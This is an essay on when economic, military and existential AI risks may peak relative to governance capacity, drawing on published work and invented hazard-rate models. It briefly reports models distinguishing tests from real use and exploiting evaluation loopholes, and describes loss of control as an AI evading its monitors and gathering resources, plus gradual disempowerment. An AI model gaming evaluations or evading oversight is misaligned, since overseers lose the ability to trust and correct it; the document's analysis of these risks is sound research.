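# When AI risks will peak and whether governance will be ready

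## AI risks, governance capacity and why their timing is compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) could put many people out of work within a few years, or help an army or a criminal group attack its enemies. In the worst case, it could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Some writers expect these dangers to peak at different times, perhaps decades apart. Governments, companies and international bodies are developing ways to deal with them, and the harm each danger does will depend partly on how far that work has progressed when the danger peaks.

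AI risks grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, and they may later decline. Governance capacity is the ability of governments, companies and international bodies to notice an AI risk, decide on a response and enforce it. When a risk exceeds that capacity, people face a danger they cannot yet handle. A modest risk that peaks early may therefore do more damage than a larger one that peaks after capacity has grown.

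Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a version of this gap as a formula, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences. C_control stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can compute it. They point out that a widening gap doesn't prove danger, because existing safeguards may still have margin to spare, and that a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

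The picture is too simple in at least two ways. Capacity needs several curves, because an office that pays unemployment benefits does not help inspect data centres. The risk and capacity curves also affect each other, because good governance lowers a risk and a frightening accident can raise capacity. The safest reading of each risk curve is the danger people would face without any new response.

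### Three families of risk

Economic disruption is the most familiar family of AI risks. If an insurer handed its claims work to AI systems within a year and its rivals followed, thousands of claims clerks could be looking for new jobs at once. Peter French's foreword to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) describes a similar case. The Luddites, skilled English weavers, smashed 1,100 textile machines in about three months from November 1811 because automated looms were ruining their trade. A strong state does not guarantee that displaced workers get help. The British government had plenty of capacity to respond, but used it to protect the machines, making it a hanging offence to break one and sending in the army.

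The second family of risks is military use and other deliberate misuse, in which AI produces the harm its users intended. For example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by over 100 experts from many countries, cites AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that groups associated with states are using AI tools to assist in cyber operations.

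The third is existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which no recovery is possible, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, possibly in comfort, but can never regain a say in civilisation's future. Disempowerment need not start with a disaster. Ministries and firms might hand over consequential decisions to AI systems one by one until there is no workable way to take those decisions back. Loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct them, is one route to existential catastrophe. But it can also happen on a small scale and do limited damage, and a war or an act of sabotage could lead to an existential catastrophe even if every AI system worked as its owner intended.

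Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by cause instead, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place loss of control under malfunctions and labour-market effects under systemic risks. An army using AI as its government intends does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A separate category for military risk is useful because its timing is also part of the dispute.

Evidence about one family of risks does not carry over to another. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, a financial collapse or a regional war falls far short of extinction, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who argues that one would lead to the other has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. A rise in AI-assisted hacking therefore shows that misuse has begun, but by itself it is weak evidence about when existential risk will be highest.

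### What governance capacity consists of

If a country forbids companies to release any AI model that would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, regulators need information about what each model can do. They also need scientists with the expertise to design the tests and interpret the results. Officials need the legal power to demand access and stop a release, and enforcing the law takes inspectors, penalties, and courts that reach a decision before the model is obsolete. Other countries also have to agree to something similar, or the model will be released elsewhere and cross the border within hours. If any of these is missing, the law will change very little.

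*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental and safety regulation, similarly separates knowledge of a risk from the capacity to control it. It divides that capacity into technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Political support matters because regulators with enough information, staff and legal authority can still back down when an industry that employs many voters objects.

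A statute can also fail because circumstances change after it is passed. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) gives the example of the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Congress set increasingly strict requirements for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied all of them to the ozone standard at the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the form of the standard, so the requirements no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revision followed. Legal authority and enforcement were in place, but Congress had provided no way to update the requirements in light of new information.

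AI governance currently has information and expertise but little legal power. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but most such risk management remains voluntary. Governance capacity can also fall if the information becomes less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release.

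### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and peak

The hazard rate of a catastrophe is the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe throughout that period is e^(−H), or about 1 − H when H is small. A risk peaks when its hazard rate is highest.

Three invented risks show how far these can come apart. The decade columns give the hazard rate per year.

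| Invented risk | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 | Years 31–40 | Rates added up | Chance of avoiding it for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 15% | 86% |
| Plateau | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20% | 82% |
| Late riser | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 16% | 85% |

A risk's peak marks when it is most intense but doesn't measure the total risk. Plateau's rate never exceeds half of Spike's peak rate, yet Plateau is the most likely of the three to occur within 40 years.

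Spike and Late riser have nearly the same total but require quite different plans. After 40 years, Spike is mostly over, whereas Late riser is at its highest so far and may rise further. Someone who predicts only that Late riser will begin in the second decade hasn't predicted when it will peak, or whether it will. To claim a peak, you need a reason for the hazard rate to fall afterwards, such as better defences or people giving up the dangerous activity. It also matters whether the hazard is a state risk, which accumulates as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, or a transition risk, which people run once in moving from one technological condition to another.

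These terms suit events that either happen or don't. Job losses come in degrees, so an economist has to choose a threshold, such as unemployment above 15 percent for a full year, before estimating a hazard rate for economic disruption. A different threshold may move the peak. A rate for existential catastrophe is even harder to estimate because there are no past cases, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a number on extinction.

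### The pacing problem

The standard reason for expecting governance capacity to lag is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes two parts of the problem: many laws assume that conditions will not change, as the ozone rules did, and the institutions that could update those laws are getting slower.

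Legislatures take up a subject when political conditions allow it, often after a disaster, and may not return to it for years or decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis for each new rule to survive in court, which lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent, and cases take a long time. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's market power in 2001, it remarked that the conduct at issue was six years old and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". For comparison, Bengio and colleagues report that in the year before February 2026, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from ones that take a programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour.

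Marchant describes his legal cases as anecdotal and concedes that scholars dispute how far ossification goes and what causes it. His technology figures are mixed evidence. Internet hosts rose from 213 in 1981 to over 541 million in 2008, but a count of hosts doesn't measure how much new law was needed. A fair reading is that the lag is real and common, but its size has to be established case by case.

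### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a parliament able to legislate overnight would face a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*).

The other half of the dilemma is that by the time people can see the harm, changing the technology has become "costly and slow", a phrase that *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes from Collingridge's book. His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see these problems, but by then other technologies and whole industries depended on the car as it was.

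Collingridge concluded that people should stop trying to predict and instead make decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this advice still requires prediction. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because foresight comes in degrees. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

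The record since 1980 supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators often lagged behind a new technology and then caught up, especially when it caused harm in an already familiar way. But the article counts late control as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Extinction fails that condition, though unemployment may meet it. The article also lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest things to manage, and general-purpose AI seems to fit that description.

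### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A law can stay in force long after the science behind it has changed. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that about half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, yet, as Marchant recounts, Congress did not update the rule until 1996. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the larger danger is rushing to govern new technology, because the law may then no longer be durable or apply equally to everyone.

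In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of danger because waiting for it could have meant waiting until an attack happened. This reasoning is strongest where the harm is irreversible. It is much weaker for a labour-market rule that a government could introduce a year late and still get most of the benefit.

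### What depends on the answer

Which risk to prepare for first depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the risk peaks. Suppose unemployment peaks in 5 years and a support scheme takes 2 years to set up, while existential risk peaks in 20 years and the necessary treaty takes 25 years to negotiate and enforce. Work on the treaty would need to start first, even though existential risk peaks later, because it is already 5 years late and work on the scheme can wait 3 years.

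The other question is whether waiting improves safety. If capacity grows faster than risk, slowing AI down narrows the gap between them. If the hazard rate stays high during the wait, as in Plateau, every extra year adds to the cumulative risk, and delay helps only if people use it to bring the rate down. Moving Spike's peak back ten years helps very little if nobody builds capacity in that time.

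---

This correction is for the editor and is not part of the section. The last sentence under "The pacing problem" contains a stray first-person clause. It should read: "The lag seems real and common, and its size has to be established case by case."

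## Arguments for the order in which AI risks will peak

Each AI risk can peak only when several conditions hold at once, so its timing depends largely on the condition that takes longest to meet. Firms have to reorganise before AI can replace much of their workforce, and armies have to learn how to fight with AI. Loss of control depends more on what the AI systems themselves can do. These conditions could be met decades apart, or almost together if AI that automates research removed most of the delays.

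### Economic disruption and slow diffusion

Before AI can put millions of people out of work, a model has to do their work reliably and someone has to turn it into a product. Firms then have to buy the product and reorganise around it. Reorganising is usually the slowest step, and it can require new contracts, new insurance and sometimes a change in the law. The job losses would become a national crisis only if thousands of firms reorganised within a few years of each other.

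In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for slow change on the chain from AI methods to applications to adoption. They expect the transformative effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took almost forty years. The British magazine *Prospect* highlights two of the essay's AI examples: hospital tools for predicting sepsis, which often fail in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than their makers hoped because roads present so many unusual situations.

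Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version into ordinary use, is easy to confuse with access. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using a leading system every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of figure in the September 2025 issue of their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users were using one on any given day. Narayanan makes a similar comparison in his World Bank slides, noting that about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

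Those usage figures are more than a year old and may well be out of date, but a higher number of users wouldn't show that firms are reorganising quickly. That depends on how deeply AI changes the way firms work, which Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* separates from how many firms adopt it. A new breakthrough wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing fast.

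Automation of physical work faces further delays. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists capital costs, safety certification, site integration and maintenance among the obstacles to AI-controlled robots. Once firms have dealt with these, a software update could improve many machines at once, faster than regulators in each industry could adjust. Adoption might therefore be slow for years and then speed up. Official statistics could also miss the start. When robots take over transport inside a warehouse but workers still pick and pack, employment figures look the same although the job has changed.

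Slow diffusion lowers the economic peak as well as delaying it. Eliminating 30 percent of jobs over 3 years removes 10 percent a year, while eliminating them over 30 years removes 1 percent a year. With careers of about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire annually, so the slower change could happen largely through retirement, at least if young people can see which occupations to avoid. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will diffuse slowly, a severe economic crisis in the near future is less likely, and there may be no sharp peak at all.

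It would also give institutions decades to prepare, though governments couldn't leave all AI law until later. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms from AI already in use or soon to arrive, including deepfakes and labour displacement.

### Military use and misuse

An army that wants to use a new AI model has to buy access from a company willing to sell or build its own model. Procurement is slow, since US military budgets take about two years to go from first plans to spending, and the system still has to work on classified networks. Commanders also need doctrine, meaning a shared understanding of what the system is for, how to fight with it and who may approve an attack. Doctrine often takes longest to develop. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916. In 1940, 24 years later, France had at least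 as many tanks as Germany and still lost, partly because the German army had learned to combine them with radio and aircraft.

War shortens these steps because an army under attack will improvise within weeks instead of studying a system for years. When military AI risk peaks may therefore depend on when a war starts, which has little to do with how mature the technology is.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a criminal group can skip procurement and doctrine. Thompson had agreed with them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI will affect jobs slowly, but disagreed about safety. By their account, he thinks AI is different because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't know about. They answer that misuse depends on the offence-defence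 balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

They cite computer security as a precedent. In the early days of the internet, worms spread through networks and 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with better patching, automated testing and payments for people who reported flaws. Programs that find vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

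There is good reason to expect misuse to peak and then decline, because attackers get an advantage first and defenders then catch up. But the defenders include schools, hospitals and power companies, which adopt new technology slowly. The same delays that protect jobs could keep these organisations exposed for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that these organisations will be at real risk and want governments to pay for their defences.

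A biological attack takes more steps than a cyberattack. The attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at several points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Access is the slowest step in some cyberattacks, but probably not in a biological attack.

### Loss of control and automated AI research

For loss of control to end in an existential catastrophe, an AI system would have to be able to carry out long plans and evade the people and software monitoring it. It would also have to pursue aims its developers didn't intend, and obtain enough money, computing power or control over infrastructure to do lasting damage. Every attempt to stop it would then have to fail. The necessary capabilities will probably take longest to arrive, and nobody knows how capable a system would have to be.

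That list doesn't include wide adoption, so in principle a system used only inside the company that built it could be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most on this point with people who worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and that many of the limits on its power can lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think it isn't particularly hard to control AI without giving it the right aims. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with their claims about slow diffusion and limits on the speed of AI progress.

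The slow-diffusion view is harder to apply to an AI company's own research department, which doesn't have to win over outside customers, employs engineers who know the technology well, and can reorganise without asking anyone's permission. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 forecast from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that leading laboratories would automate large parts of their research and engineering, and that their effective workforces would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The larger figure counts AI systems as staff and gives little indication of whether discoveries would increase in proportion.

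Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could bring the threshold much closer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) first estimates how fast effective computing power is already growing. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same hardware about 3 times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. The paper doesn't claim that AI would become 10 billion times more capable, and returns may well diminish.

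Self-improvement could make the growth rate rise. In the simplest version, dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 6 and the one after that 3, so in theory an infinite number of doublings fit into 24 months. Real systems run into limits long before that, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off into an S-shape. They say nobody knows when this will happen, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

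Narayanan and Kapoor think recursive self-improvement is a long way off and wouldn't produce superintelligence, because better technical design doesn't remove bottlenecks in the outside world. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if recursive self-improvement does happen. Bengio and colleagues say progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue as before or accelerate dramatically.

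### How automated research could compress the peaks

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the best-known case against expecting much time between the peaks. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort would begin to grow at closer to the AI rate, and a century of technological progress might fit into a decade or less.

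New weapons, mass automation and very capable AI systems could then arrive within a few years of one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty for governments by imagining the twentieth century sped up tenfold. The 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, with Kennedy and Khrushchev thinking no faster than they did. A government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of new technology before the next election. Officials could use AI to draft rules, analyse evidence and monitor compliance, but it is much less clear that AI would help legislatures compromise or rival powers trust each other ten times sooner.

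One serious objection is that ideas may become harder to find, and another is that clinical trials and power stations take time however clever the researchers are. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said a central disagreement was over claims that the transformation will happen within a year or two. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't require every delay to disappear. If one risk would otherwise peak 20 years after another, speeding up three quarters of that interval tenfold would shrink the gap to 6.5 years (5 years unchanged plus 15 years compressed to 1.5).

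AI risks may also peak more than once. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes is perhaps more likely than one large step when human-level AI arrives. A country might then get through one dangerous transition with its old institutions barely intact and find the next already under way.

### Gradual disempowerment

Existential risk could also arrive late and without any sudden event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their say over the future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI supplied most of the labour and AI companies most of the tax revenue, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

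The effects of replacing people with AI can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from it can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which may produce laws and attitudes that favour further replacement. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps a person checking every decision pays more and moves more slowly than a competitor that doesn't.

Gradual disempowerment can't peak until AI has taken over much of the economy and government, so its timing depends partly on how quickly AI diffuses through the economy. If diffusion takes decades, this risk probably peaks after the labour-market disruption is over, perhaps long after. Its hazard rate is hard to define, though, because the closest thing to a catastrophe is the point after which people can no longer reverse the change, and they may not notice when they pass it.

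Narayanan and Kapoor describe a different future, in which people and organisations stay in charge and more and more jobs consist of controlling AI. Voters could also insist on taxes, public ownership or human decision-makers while they still have the power. This seems quite plausible in a single well-run democracy, but it is harder if countries that hand more decisions to AI grow richer or stronger than those that don't.

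This risk may be hard to govern even though it develops slowly, because part of the danger is that officials lose the ability to make and enforce decisions themselves. Governance capacity may therefore shrink during the decades in which it was expected to grow.

### Adaptation buffers

Policymakers can prepare for misuse without knowing when it will peak, provided they get enough warning. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this warning period an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The first AI system with the capability is expensive, and only a few companies can build one. Costs then fall and other developers catch up. Toner wants governments to use this time to strengthen defences, because she doubts they can permanently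 stop the capability from spreading.

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough measure of the buffer. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't take it back or force users to keep the safeguards on. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the overall lag at about four months.

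Suppose a closed model first gives novices real help with making a pathogen on 1 January. At the average lag of about four months, an open-weight model can do the same by the beginning of May. If a parliament starts work on a law in January and takes two years, the law arrives 20 months too late. Two years would be fast. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and according to Liu, its requirements for one main group of high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. That is nearly 80 months, about twenty times the average lag.

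Four months is enough time to patch software or tell DNA suppliers what to look for if the people responsible already have the staff and authority. A legislature has to act before the capability appears, for instance by passing a law that lets an agency impose predefined restrictions as soon as a model crosses a specified threshold in testing.

The four-month figure can overstate or understate how long attackers must wait for a dangerous capability. It is an average across general capabilities, and open models may lag by more or less on a particular dangerous skill. If attackers can jailbreak a closed model, the wait is close to zero. The wait may be longer if an open model is too expensive for most people to run at the scale they need.

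The delay due to cost can be calculated separately. If a job costs C₀ today, an attacker can afford C, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the attacker has to wait ln(C₀/C) / ln(r) years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. They also cite a study in which prices for reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year on average.

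| Cost of the job at first | What the attacker can spend | Wait if costs fall 4-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | none | none |
| $1 million | $10,000 | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| $1 million | $1,000 | 5 years | 2.7 years |

The job and budgets in the table are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. A state-backed group may have to wait only until the model is available, while a lone attacker may have to wait years longer. Each new capability starts this process again, so misuse is more likely to peak several times than once.

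Defences can bring each peak down. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points to pedestrian road collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom, both of which rose and later fell. Speed limits helped reduce the collisions, and people generally adapt better when there is a plan for it. Both declines took decades, so neither is an encouraging precedent for adapting quickly.

### Whether the peaks fall in different decades

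In a common version of the timing argument, economic disruption comes first, military danger next and existential risk last, each in its own decade. The table below tests that order with invented numbers. It assumes that, left to themselves, armies need 12 years from now to develop doctrine for advanced AI and firms need 25 years to reorganise. It also assumes that the loss-of-control threshold is the point at which AI can automate research. Each entry shows how many years from now the slowest requirement is met.

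| Invented assumptions | Armies | Firms | Loss-of-control threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion, late threshold | 12 | 25 | 40 |
| Slow diffusion, early threshold | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| Early threshold, and all remaining delays shrink tenfold | 5.7 | 7 | 5 |
| Early threshold, and only half of each remaining delay shrinks tenfold | 8.9 | 16 | 5 |

Only the first row puts existential risk last, and even there armies are ready before firms. The popular order would require firms to reorganise in less than 12 years or armies to be slower than assumed. In the second row, slow diffusion reverses the order of the economic and existential risks. Anyone who cites slow diffusion to show that existential risk is far away therefore needs a separate argument for a late threshold, because the longer firms take to reorganise, the more likely it is that loss of control comes first.

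Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on how it is defined, and they decline to look beyond the world their essay describes. So their essay can't be cited to support an existential peak around 2060. Expert forecasts for AI that matches humans across most intellectual work range from a few years to several decades, which covers every row in the table.

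The claim that AI risks will peak in different decades is more plausible if it is about gradual disempowerment, which follows economic diffusion more or less by definition. It is also more plausible for a severe labour-market shock that needs only one cheap product in one large occupation, such as customer service, and little reorganisation. Such a shock could come well before broad automation or loss of control. But "economic disruption" then means something much narrower than it did at the start of the argument.

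The dates in the table mark when a risk could become serious, not when its hazard rate would start to fall. If no one finds a dependable way to control AI systems, loss of control could remain a state risk with no peak.

A government can start preparing without settling the order in which the risks will peak. *Radical Optionality* argues for keeping options open, assuming only a real possibility of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do. On that view, information-gathering and skilled staff are good investments because they would help in any of the four rows.

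### How earlier shocks change later risks

An early crisis would change the risks that peak later, and could easily make them less or more severe. The discussion so far has left this out by treating each risk as having its own timetable.

Mass unemployment would get the attention of voters and legislators, and crises have often produced new rules. But it might also leave a government with less money. Payroll taxes alone supply about a third of US federal revenue, so a 15 percent fall in total wages would cut revenue by about 5 percent, even before the government paid any extra benefits. Taxes on AI profits could make up the difference, but only if the profits are taxable in the countries where people lost their jobs. Liu gives Germany as an extreme case of a shock hitting a weak state. Unemployment there more than quadrupled between mid-1929 and early 1932, to over 6 million, when the state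 had little money to spend and the political order was fragile. Liu says slow institutions were only one cause of the breakdown that followed.

Even a successful response to an earlier risk might build capacity that is of little use against later ones. An exception would be the ability to track automation firm by firm, because officials could also use it to notice when people were handing over decisions they might not get back.

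A military shock seems more likely to strengthen some kinds of governance capacity and weaken others. After a serious AI-assisted attack, a government might quickly gain the power to inspect data centres and stop a model's release. It would probably also classify more information and trust its rivals less, which would make international inspection harder. RAND, a US research organisation, describes national competition over AI as five races, including races to gain military power, develop human-level AI and manage large-scale AI risk. Several of these need the same scientists and budgets, and a frightened government may put military power first. If the next danger is loss of control in a secret military programme, extra legal authority over private companies will do little good.

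Economic trouble could also delay the loss-of-control threshold by cutting investment, though perhaps not by much. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective computing power grows 11.25-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes about 2.9 years. If spending on hardware stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would grow 4.5-fold a year and the same increase would take about 4.6 years. The delay could be longer, because algorithms would probably improve more slowly with less computing power available for experiments. A profitable boom would bring the threshold closer by paying for larger models sooner.

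Later risks can also affect earlier ones, because people act on what they expect. If a government believes a rival is two years from superintelligence, it has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres now or to cut short the safety testing of its own systems. Such sabotage could start a war even if the government's estimate is wrong.

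## Mathematical models of risk that rises and then falls

Slow diffusion and automated research may explain when an AI risk starts to grow, but not why it would later shrink. A mathematical model of the argument has to include a mechanism that brings the hazard rate back down.

### The condition for a peak

The simplest version is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. It defines the hazard rate as the danger created by AI capabilities divided by governance capacity. A ratio's growth rate is roughly its numerator's growth rate minus its denominator's, so the hazard rate rises while danger grows faster than capacity and peaks when capacity starts to grow faster.

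Suppose danger grows by 30 percent a year at first, this rate falls by 2 percentage points each year, and capacity grows at a steady 10 percent. The hazard peaks when the two growth rates are equal, after 10 years. Until then, the gap between them shrinks evenly from 20 points to zero, averaging 10 points. Over the 10 years, that adds up to 100 percent of continuous growth, which multiplies the hazard by e, or about 2.7. In general, if danger starts growing at rate a, that rate falls by b each year, and capacity grows at rate c, the hazard peaks after (a − c)/b years at e^((a − c)²/2b) times its starting level.

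| Initial growth of danger | Growth of capacity | Year of peak | Peak hazard (start = 1) | Chance that the catastrophe ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 55 | 69% |
| 30% | 20% | 5 | 1.3 | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 15 | 9.5 | 16% |

The last column assumes a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and that danger levels off once its growth reaches zero.

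In this model, later peaks are higher because danger has been outgrowing capacity for longer, so the extra time to prepare is less reassuring than people sometimes think. The peak in the second row takes twice as long to arrive as the peak in the first and is twenty times as high.

The date of the peak depends on how fast danger and capacity grow, not on their levels. If governments doubled their capacity at the start and it then grew at the same 10 percent a year, the hazard would be half as large in every year but would still peak in year 10. If capacity didn't grow until year 5, the hazard would also peak in year 10, but at 4.5 times its starting level. If danger's growth settled at 15 percent a year, the hazard would never peak.

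Dividing capability by control is also a modeling choice, and Sienicki and Sienicki subtract control from capability instead. If capability rises from 100 to 150 while control rises from 50 to 90, the difference grows from 50 to 60 but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement of capability and control and still disagree about whether risk has peaked.

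### Faster technology and cumulative risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes humanity more or less likely to survive. They write cumulative risk over all future time as X, so the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). They leave out natural catastrophes, citing an estimate that the chance of one is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

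Surviving indefinitely is possible only if X, the total hazard over all time, is finite. A constant hazard does not meet this condition. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 90 percent over a century, 37 percent over a thousand years, and almost zero over ten thousand. Even a falling hazard can fall too slowly, since one that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, still adds up to infinity.

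In their first model the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. That makes it a state risk. They then add up the risk by technology level instead of by year:

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)⁻¹ dA

The term (dA/dt)⁻¹ is the time spent at each level, so cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by that time, summed across levels. Suppose three stages of technology carry hazards of 0.1, 1 and 0.2 percent a year, each lasts ten years, and the danger then ends. The total is 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the annual risk still peaks at 1 percent, and does so sooner, but the total falls to 6.5 percent. If progress stops permanently at the second stage, the risk stays at 1 percent a year until the catastrophe happens.

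In this model, acceleration is not a mistake, although people living through it would see the hazard climb faster and could easily conclude that it was. At worst, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because the cumulative hazard X was already infinite and skipping a few years leaves it infinite. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite X finite.

Supporters of faster AI development have adopted this argument. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. But the result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, so it doesn't apply if AI speeds up but safety research or regulation doesn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more good than speeding up or slowing down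 all research.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, further concludes that a pause merely increases exposure. But the certain catastrophe in the model comes from stopping forever. A two-year pause at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, and governance could improve enough in that time to outweigh the added risk. Models of optimal delay address whether it would.

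### Governance on a fixed timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth. Safety policy multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^−2, so policy improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2). Its sum over all time is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. If k is 1 or higher, the sum is infinite and the probability of surviving forever is zero.

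Their formula starts from a hazard of 1 per year, far too high to be realistic. Starting from 1 percent a year divides every total by 100:

| k | Hazard rate over time | Cumulative risk over all time | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls quickly | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | falls | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | falls | 10% | 4% |
| 1 | falls | infinite | 5% |
| 1.5 | falls slowly | infinite | 17% |
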